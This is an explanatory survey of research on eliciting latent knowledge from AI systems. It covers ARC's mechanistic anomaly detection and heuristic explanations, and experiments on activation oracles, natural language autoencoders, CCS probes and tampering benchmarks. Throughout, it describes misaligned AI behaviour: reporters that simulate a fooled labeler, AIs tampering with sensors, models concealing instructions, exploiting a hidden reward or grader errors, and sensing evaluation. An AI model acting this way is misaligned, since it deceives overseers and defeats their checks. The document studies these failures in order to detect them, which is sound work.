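One option is to prefer simple reasons. The translator's reasons might consist of a few local facts, such as the connection between the two neurons. The simulator's reasons would have to cover why the predicted footage contains certain correlations, and then how inference from the footage recovers what the labeler expects. That second part could be short if the labeler thinks in a simple way, so this score might still depend on the labeler.

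Another approach is to prefer reporters whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor rather than from their own machinery. ARC had no definition of this distinction. Taken literally, this criterion might also accept a reporter that reads the predictor's own model of the labeler, because the machinery that makes such a reporter consistent is inside the predictor.

ARC thought a third way might be more principled. It starts with a hypothesis H: the predictor and the labeler are reasoning about the same reality, and the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models that stand for the same things. Consistency then counts as evidence for H, according to

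odds of H afterwards = odds of H before × P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labeler has 40 separate expectations about how things behave, and that a random reporter would satisfy each one half the time by luck. A reporter matching the right concepts satisfies all 40, so it is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely to do so as a random one. If the odds of a correct match were only 1 to 2³⁰ beforehand (about one in a billion), satisfying all 40 raises them to 2⁴⁰/2³⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

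The human simulator also satisfies all 40 expectations, because its program searches for values of the labeler's variables that satisfy them. A program that does this would pass whether or not it had matched anything in the predictor correctly, so its success is about as probable without H as with it. The ratio of these probabilities is close to 1, so the odds stay at about one in a billion.

This version would treat simulators of a skeptical labeler and a credulous one alike, since both achieve consistency through search. It uses the labeler's general expectations but not her conclusions about particular nights. It might also catch the reporter that fakes its correlations, because that reporter achieves consistency by calculating what the checks will test. However, an algorithm would have to recognize such a search inside a large model and estimate how likely a random reporter is to pass,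 and ARC had no method for either.

### Heuristic arguments

About a year later, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* reported that the center had shifted almost entirely to this approach. The main task was to define what counts as an explanation.

ARC looked for a formal theory of heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that later arguments may revise. It did not require proofs because, if a predictor simulates physics in detail, nobody expects to prove from its parameters that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next. ARC hoped the theory would let it define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes formalizing heuristic arguments as the subject of the 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

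The presumption of independence means treating two facts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians use it to estimate the frequency of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 13.8² ≈ 191 numbers. But almost all primes are odd, and if n is odd then so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, to about one in 127. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but arguments of this kind have convinced mathematicians that there are.

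An explanation of a predictor would use the same kind of reasoning. Without an argument that the millions of pixels in a forecast are related, we would presume they are not, and an image of a diamond would be an extremely unlikely coincidence. The explanation would describe the structure in the predictor that makes such images common.

### Flagging an unusual reason

With an explanation like this, the vault's owner might not need a reporter. Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from atoms whose arrangement stays the same. If the predictor also forecasts an intact diamond for a new plan, the owner can check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast.

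If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the pictures match only because he chose a fake that looks the same. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the check. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave identical atoms in the same positions.

ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. In general, f(x) is some number computed by a model, such as a score for whether the predicted footage shows a diamond. Given a training set D and a new input x\*, the question is how much of the difference

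f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary over D. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model may process an unusual input in the normal way, or a normal-looking one in an abnormal way, and ARC wants to detect the second kind of case.

ARC proposed a small test in the Game of Life. A 100-by-100 grid has sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the training cases, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has traveled between them. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so 50 cells take 200 steps. In a new case, two different gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The method being tested should detect that the same readings now have a different cause.

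The method does not translate "diamond", "robber" or "camera" into the predictor's variables, so the difficulty of translating, which favors the human simulator, doesn't arise in the same form. But the method requires a training set in which the diamond almost always looked safe because it was safe.

"Almost always" is enough because of how ARC would choose among partial explanations. The experimenter picks a small number ε, larger than the share of safe-looking training cases that might have a bad cause. She calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking cases. A new case passes only if every plausibly good set accounts for it.

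Suppose ε is 0.2% and the reasons in training have these invented shares:

| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share | Share left without it | Can a plausibly good set omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 70% | 30% | No |
| A defense stopped the thief | 29.9% | 70.1% | No |
| The sensors were compromised | 0.1% | 99.9% | Yes |

The method accepts a new case that depends on a defense and rejects one that depends on compromised sensors. The experimenter never has to identify the bad cases or define tampering, but she does have to judge that the training set as a whole is good. If a careless experimenter let tampering into 1% of the cases, reasons other than tampering would account for only 99% of them. Every plausibly good set of reasons would then include tampering, and the method would accept tampering in new cases too.

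False alarms are another problem. Suppose a billion equally common mechanisms kept the diamond looking safe and ε were one in a billion. A plausibly good set could then omit any one of them, so the method could flag a normal case. ARC considers this mild because a smaller ε would prevent it. False alarms would be more serious if nobody had tried to steal the diamond in training, because a clever new defense would then be as unfamiliar as tampering, and the method would flag both.

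ARC's suggested remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defense works, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with both, the readings don't share that cause. The modified test looks for a partial explanation that accounts for each reading in the new case separately but explains as little as possible of the agreement between them. With tampering, the explanation can attribute each reading to the tampering and leave out the link that makes them agree, because explaining the training data didn't require that link. With a new defense, any explanation of either reading relies on the diamond being safe, which already accounts for their agreement in training. ARC thought this approach was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but mostly put it aside until it had a better theory of explanations.

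It also considered that tampering is fragile. If only half of a plan to fool two cameras is carried out, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal, whereas half of an honest defense usually just fails. Removing parts of a plan might therefore reveal tampering by making the footage inconsistent. But if a robber is tampering with the cameras and the vault is protecting the cameras, carrying out only half of the vault's defense may also make the footage inconsistent.

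### Explaining whole networks

All of this assumes that the explanations exist. ARC thinks they do because of the no-coincidence principle. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) describes it informally as the claim that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible.

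Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a directory entry on this research, lists work by Neyman on a computational version of the principle. ARC often illustrates the idea with reversible circuits, which map each string of N bits to an N-bit output from which the input can be recovered. There are (2^N)! ways to rearrange the strings, or about 21 trillion when N is 4. If a randomly built 4-bit circuit behaved like a random rearrangement, it would have about a 1 in 21 trillion chance of leaving every string unchanged. When a circuit leaves them all unchanged, the principle implies that there is a structural reason, for example that its second half undoes its first.

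In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reoriented its research around a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's more recent account, explains the difference with the question of whether more of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. To answer it, one can score each number +1 if that count is even and −1 if it is odd, then estimate the average.

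Suppose 1,000 numbers chosen at random have a total score of +40. Sampling estimates the average score over all 2³⁰ numbers as 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming the other numbers resemble these. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 1,000 results then give no information about the rest, whose expected total is zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

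A labeler who trusts a reporter because it answered 10,000 questions correctly is relying on sampling. Someone making a mechanistic estimate can't infer that a model's average loss is low just because it was low on the inputs tested, or that its neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated in a sample.

ARC conjectures that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as good as sampling, on average over networks with random parameters. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For one standard type of network, ARC has an algorithm that outperforms sampling in this sense. The algorithm follows statistics of the activations from layer to layer.

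Trained networks are not random, so the estimator also needs advice about the structure that training has created. ARC plans to collect this advice during training. Obfuscation, which could disguise a human simulator, could also hide this structure in a finished network, but recording each structure as it forms might avoid that problem.

If the plan works, ARC would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower that estimate, even if no catastrophe has appeared in testing. Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. According to the same account, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly paused.

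### Whose knowledge an explanation should match

Matolcsi is skeptical because some facts about a trained network have no explanation inside it and have to be accepted as brute facts. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the names appear that way in its training data. But we can't also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, because that behavior might be deceptive.

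Other facts have explanations that the model lacks. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without learning what connects them. An algorithm that rewards good explanations might then use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the facts that matter for safety. Matolcsi concludes that the quality of an explanation would probably have to depend on what the model knows. Quality would then be learner-specific again, with the model as the learner instead of the labeler. He also doubts that "what the model knows" has a clear enough meaning.

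He also points to explanations that rely on goals. People expect food in a shop because its employees are competent and have the job of stocking the shelves. By the same reasoning, people can expect cameras to show a diamond because a competent AI has the goal of making them show one. This explanation holds whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras.

A reply from ARC in 2026 says that several of these points applied to an older plan. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to treat only facts about the outside data as given. It imagines a family of estimators

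G_m(X | π)

where X is the quantity to estimate, m the computing budget and π the explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, a single π of roughly the same size should help to answer typical questions about it. Unimportant details go into the computation instead of into π, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts deserve an explanation. Among facts about the data, ARC would prefer simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" takes few parameters to express, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model.

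The reply addresses the choice of what to explain by making the explanation cover all the structure the network has learned. This is closer to a learner-agnostic standard but makes the task much larger. ARC has done little work so far on separating facts about the data from facts about the network. ARC also accepts Matolcsi's point that if an AI builds another AI, it will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and offers no guarantee for that case.

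In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. His announcement, *Returning to ARC*, describes two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behavior is not much harder than finding the behavior by training, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. He still expects explanations to help define training goals by the causes of what people observe, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because it may not be able to find the explanations at all.

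## What experiments on language models show

ARC's theory of explanation is unfinished, but researchers can already train one language model to describe another's activations in words. The model under study, called the target, plays the role of the predictor, and a second model, the describer, plays the role of the reporter. To find out whether the describer is translating, an experimenter needs facts that the target knows and the describer couldn't have worked out. Nobody can identify such facts in a target that knows more than any person, but with present models an experimenter can create them by training the target on facts withheld from the describer.

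### Describers that use their own knowledge

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of describer. Patchscopes uses a copy of the target model with no further training, and inserts one of the target's activations while the copy processes a question. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the copy on questions and answers about activations, then inserts the activations for a whole text. For example, the target might read a text that mentions the United States, and the describer would have to name the country's currency. Other questions concerned athletes, foods, products and stars.

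For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. The table gives average accuracy for two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

| What answers the question | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary copy, text only | 64% | 68% |

A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a describer has learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the text. The describer could recover the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the target's input from its activations. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the reconstruction also averaged 64%. In the vault example, a reporter like this would recover the footage from z and then reason about it as the human simulator does, but with a language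 model's knowledge in place of the labeler's.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people with a country of origin, a favorite food and four other attributes. They trained the target, but not the describer, on biographies of these people. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the names suggested the attributes, but only 3% of the time when the attributes were shuffled among the people. When they made up the attributes as well as the people, both methods scored zero on all six questions.

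In the shuffled case, the describer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The describer was answering from its own associations with the names, much as the human simulator answers from the labeler's beliefs.

Li and colleagues then trained a describer on the made-up facts and paired it with a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful describer would have scored zero, because the target did not contain the facts. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses from a short list of options, but even a wrong guess from that list would have come from the describer. So replacing the describer can change the description even when the target stays the same.

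### Secrets kept from the describer

These failures might come from narrow training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million examples of several kinds. Their oracles answer questions about a target's instructions and classify texts from the target's activations. They also predict the words that came just before or after the text that produced the activations, a task that needs no human labels. Each activation v enters the oracle at a placeholder word, where the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation h after rescaling it to the same length:

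h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

One test applied the oracle to 20 copies of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, each of which had learned to help users guess a secret word without stating it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so it couldn't have learned the words in training. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a larger Llama model followed instructions that it had learned to conceal. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

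Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the test, with invented people and shuffled attributes. The oracles for the open models got about 14% right, up from about 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. These scores are low, but the oracles had no other source for the facts, so some of the answers must have come from the target's activations. The low scores are therefore better evidence of translation than a high score on questions that anyone could answer from the text.

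It isn't clear how far the evidence generalizes, because training a target on a single secret may shift its activations in an unusually regular way, making the secret easy to detect. The researchers tried to limit this by using ordinary conversation for 90% of the secret-word models' training data.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a study from March 2026, tested the released oracles in more ordinary settings. One of its experiments closely resembles the comparison of two latent states with the same footage. It used 25 problems, each in two versions, one complete and one missing something necessary, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle received the activations of the target model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, for short neutral phrases in its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and had to report whether the target was missing information.

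| Problem | Words at the tested point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on identical words whether the target had all the information or lacked some. It never correctly named what was missing. This counts against the oracle only if the activations at those few words record that something is missing, and they may not. But the oracle also wrongly reported missing information in more than half of the complete problems, so its verdicts would be of little use either way.

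When the researchers asked oracles about topics that Chinese models lie about, the oracles answered at least as well without any activations. Each oracle had started as a copy of the same model and already contained the censored facts. In another experiment, the researchers edited the target's earlier reasoning so that it would change course for a different reason. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, and each time it repeated a keyword from just before the tested words.

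Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train away this habit. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. The label comes from what the target writes next, so nobody has to judge what it was thinking. But the labels cover only thoughts that later appear in the text. In the vault example, the equivalent method would label the theft only if it later showed on camera.

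With this and other changes, the score on the team's new benchmark, where zero is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and report that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. They suggest asking an oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. On the secret-word task, this kept 19.4% of the items and raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. This filter removes wild guesses but would not remove a human simulator, which makes the same mistake every time.

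They also dispute how bad the earlier results were. Some oracles answer "no" to almost everything, which hides a preference that shows up in the probabilities they give to "yes" and "no". A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On a test for flattery of the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This can't fully explain the earlier results, because the March study also measured AUC on its flattery test and found only 0.55 to 0.60.

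### A describer trained by reconstruction

ARC's contest entrants had proposed rewarding a reporter for helping a second AI to guess the predictor's activations. A team at Anthropic has now built something very similar. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text e, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. The two train together to reduce the average of

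‖h − R(e)‖²

Nobody asks a question or grades an answer at this stage. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The reward alone doesn't keep the texts readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved, which is the private code ARC had warned about. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the texts the target had read. They then checked for hidden messages by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

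The descriptions contained many false statements about the text the target had processed, and the proportion of false statements did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at neighboring words were more often true. Deleting a true statement hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

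The reward may explain part of this. As an invented example, suppose a description recovers 70% of the variation, and whether the diamond is in the vault accounts for 0.1% of the variation. Getting the diamond wrong then lowers the verbalizer's reward by only about a thousandth of the total, however much the owner cares about the diamond.

Editing the descriptions gives stronger evidence that they capture something the target uses. In one example, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at one point in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers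 much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably didn't work just by making certain words more likely.

The team also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They couldn't observe suspicion directly, so they varied conditions that should raise or lower it. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and tended to mention it less when the prompts were more realistic. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced suspicion. These comparisons support a link between the descriptions and the model's suspicions, but they can't confirm any single description. In an evaluation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the researchers sampled only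 50 words from each long response.

In an audit, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the models that grade AI answers. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of those errors. Agents using the verbalizer's descriptions could find the root cause without access to the training data, and the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the suspect model, so it had presumably learned about the study too. This matters for ELK, because a verbalizer that remembers a fact hasn't shown that it can translate it from the suspect's activations. It hardly matters to an auditor, since either route reveals what the suspect knows. However, verbalizers trained on a later layer never mentioned the grading models, which suggests that memory was not the only source.

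Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted descriptions are better evidence than answers. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests a plausible guess. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which aims to reduce false descriptions, likewise uses a describer that never sees the user's question. The drawback for the vault's owner is that the description might not mention her diamond, which is what she wants to know about.

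### Whether a model explains itself better

If a describer's own knowledge can interfere, the best describer might be the target itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the privileged access hypothesis and defines it as the claim that a model interpreting itself can, with suitable prompting, draw on internal variables that outside observation doesn't reliably reveal.

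The usual test trains two models on the same data about one target. One of them is the target, and the other is a different model. If the target has privileged access, it should do better. The evidence conflicts:

- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports an advantage for the target on three kinds of explanation, even over more capable models. The kinds include the effect of replacing activations and the effect of removing parts of the input.
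- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves helped others predict their behavior more than explanations from other model families did, even when the outside explainers were stronger.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no advantage. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how each of them would behave if the input were different, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

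The survey also reports that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, than at predicting that of other models.

The results may conflict partly because the models had to explain different things. Behavior is visible from outside, so another model can learn it from enough examples, while the effect of changing an activation depends on internal details. But this doesn't explain the second study on the list, which also concerned behavior. Some of the advantage in that study could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, also showed an advantage.

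The 2025 study is the most relevant to a reporter because its right answers come from experiments. To learn the effect of removing part of the input, a researcher can remove it and observe the result. Nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds plausible, so a labeler with different opinions would produce the same labels. But "is the diamond in the room?" is not a question about the effect of an intervention on the model. To turn it into one, an experimenter would first have to find the part of the predictor that represents the diamond.

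Explainers in that study also did better the more they resembled the target. This could be because similar models represent things in similar ways, so there is less to translate. If so, starting the reporter as a copy of the predictor might make the direct translator easier to learn, but the reporter could still describe what the labeler believes about the diamond rather than the diamond itself.

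### Asking for an ideal evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a plain-language version of the contest proposal to extrapolate from increasingly careful evaluators. Each training prompt includes a description of the answer's judge. After training, the user describes an ideal judge who never appeared in the data. Harris and colleagues present this as an approach to ELK, and hope the model has already learned something about how such a judge would decide.

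In their first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on political articles written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt included a label giving the perspective. In the test, the label described an unbiased judge instead, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded whether the answers treated opposing views evenly.

| Training | Even-handed answers |
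|---|---|
| Biased articles, no labels | 49.8% |
| Biased articles, labels shuffled at random | 49.4% |
| Biased articles, correct labels | 64.8% |
| No further training | 82.0% |

Shuffled labels did not help, so extra words in the prompt were not enough on their own. Correct labels recovered about 47% of the loss from biased training (15 of 32.2 percentage points). Harris and colleagues treat these figures as evidence only of the direction of the effect, because the model that wrote the articles belongs to the same family as the grader.

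Their second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check one-digit sums. A user proposes an answer, and the model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility s:

| The user's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label expressed s as a percentage from 33% to 100%. At test time, the label was 0%. The model then approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. The results varied widely because in three of nine runs the labels did not overcome the model's tendency to agree.

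The reward table shows why labels would help. When the user is wrong, honesty earns 1 and agreement earns s. Since s also averages 1, a model that can't see the label earns the same on average either way. A model that can see it should be honest whenever s is below 1. Half of the training cases therefore already rewarded honesty over agreement, and the test required the model to extend a pattern from its training. Harris and colleagues also chose among saved versions of the model by testing them at a suggestibility of 0.25, which is outside the training range. Such a test requires knowing which sums are right.

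The vault's owner would have neither advantage. When a theft deceives every available evaluator, none of the labels rewards reporting it, and she has no correct answers to help her choose among versions. ARC's objection to the contest proposal also applies here, because the model could learn to simulate whichever judge the label describes, using the footage that judge would see. Even a perfectly careful judge would be wrong about a perfectly faked video. To get the right answer, the owner would have to describe a judge who knows what the predictor knows, and the model would have to take that description literally. Harris and colleagues worry about a related problem, that a model may assume a label refers to evaluators it has met, and discount a label that describes a seemingly impossible one. They think models will take hypothetical judges seriously to some extent, but are unsure.

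### Consistency without any labels

An earlier line of research tried to do without evaluators. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each question twice, with the answer "yes" as x⁺ and the answer "no" as x⁻. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, reads the model's activations for each version and gives a probability p that it is true. Before training the probe, the researchers subtract the average activation from each group, so that it can't just detect the words "yes" and "no". It then learns to minimize the average of

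[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is small when at least one of them is close to zero, and prevents the probe from outputting 50% for everything. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. For 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers. CCS trains its probe without labels for which answers are true, so it looked like a way to extract a model's knowledge without relying on a labeler.

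Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from other properties. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let f be any property of questions with the value 0 or 1.
2. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q).
3. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term is 0.
4. One of them is 0, so the second term is 0 too.

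The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss whatever f is. For example, f(q) could be 1 whenever the labeler would say "yes", so a probe for the labeler's opinion and a probe for the truth both have zero loss. CCS never uses her labels, but leaving them out of training does not remove her opinions from the model's activations.

The theorem allows any probe, while real CCS probes can find only properties that the model represents in a simple way. The experiments show that this restriction doesn't solve the problem. The researchers added a randomly chosen sentence to each movie review, saying either that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The probes then tended to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a simpler version, the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each prompt, and the probes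 learned to detect which word was there. These methods seem to find whatever feature stands out most. The researchers expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Known answers and a fallible labeler

Researchers can test a method on a known kind of error by training a model to make it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used 12 sets of questions to train models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on the models' activations and checked whether the probes still gave the true answer when a model prompted with Bob's name gave a false one.

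The probes usually did, especially in the model's middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the ones used to train the probe. The harder test matches the situation ARC describes, in which reliable labels exist for easy cases but not for hard ones. The results also give some support to the proposals that penalize a reporter for reading the predictor's last variables.

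These models learned to answer correctly before, or at least while, they learned to imitate Bob, so they had to represent the truth. That representation was simple enough for a probe to find, so a direct translator for such a model can be tiny. The experiment therefore shows what happens when translation is easy, whereas in ARC's counterexamples translation is assumed to be harder than simulating the labeler.

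The same researchers also tried a form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They trained a detector on activations from truthful prompts, and it distinguished these from activations on untruthful prompts with an AUC of 0.95. ARC's theory would require an explanation of the model's normal reasoning, which this detector lacked. The truthful and untruthful prompts also contained different names, and a robber's plan might not contain such an obvious cue.

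*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a test closer to the vault example. One of its four datasets consists of written descriptions of systems that protect a diamond from robbers, with several sensors that report whether the diamond is safe. When all the sensors report that it is safe, the task is to tell whether it really is or whether something has tampered with them. The team's methods beat simple alternatives on most of the data but fell short of the best possible performance. Here too, the experimenters could score the methods only because they had made the cases and knew the answers.

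A third kind of experiment tests whether a model copies mistakes that nobody meant to teach it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. They reported how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points in the gap, or 75%. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which goes against the idea that more capable models will copy errors more exactly.

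Harris and colleagues point out that the student avoided only some of the errors. They also discuss first training the student on unlabeled material related to the task, which reliably helped. This suggests that a student does better when the right concept already stands out in its activations. But Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because any model trained on human writing has had to learn how people go wrong, while GPT-4 had little need to learn how a GPT-2-level model does. A student that does not copy a small model's odd mistakes might still copy those of a labeler who confidently believes a faked video.

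### Present models and the worst case

By ARC's worst-case standard, a single failure counts for more than any number of successes. The proof about CCS assumes nothing about the model, so it applies to models of any size. A method that looks for truth through consistency between a statement and its negation needs a further condition and an argument that only the truth satisfies it.

The failures of describers carry over less directly. The invented biographies show that a describer can do well on a familiar test while still answering from its own knowledge, which is reason to distrust that test for any model. They don't show that better training would fail, and the activation oracles improved on earlier describers by training on more varied data. Similarly, the oracle's identical verdicts in 53 of 54 cases are evidence only about that oracle.

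The successes also depend on how present models were trained. Nearly all the target models learned from human writing, so concepts like a secret word or a wrong sum probably had a fairly simple form in their activations. These results would be expected both if translators stay small, as Gao hopes, and if translation becomes harder as predictors grow, as ARC thinks. Distinguishing these views would require a target model that represents the world very differently from any human, and an independent way to know the right answers. In the Game of Life, anyone can find the right answers by running the rules and looking at the grid, but a small model trained on it might still represent gliders much as people do.
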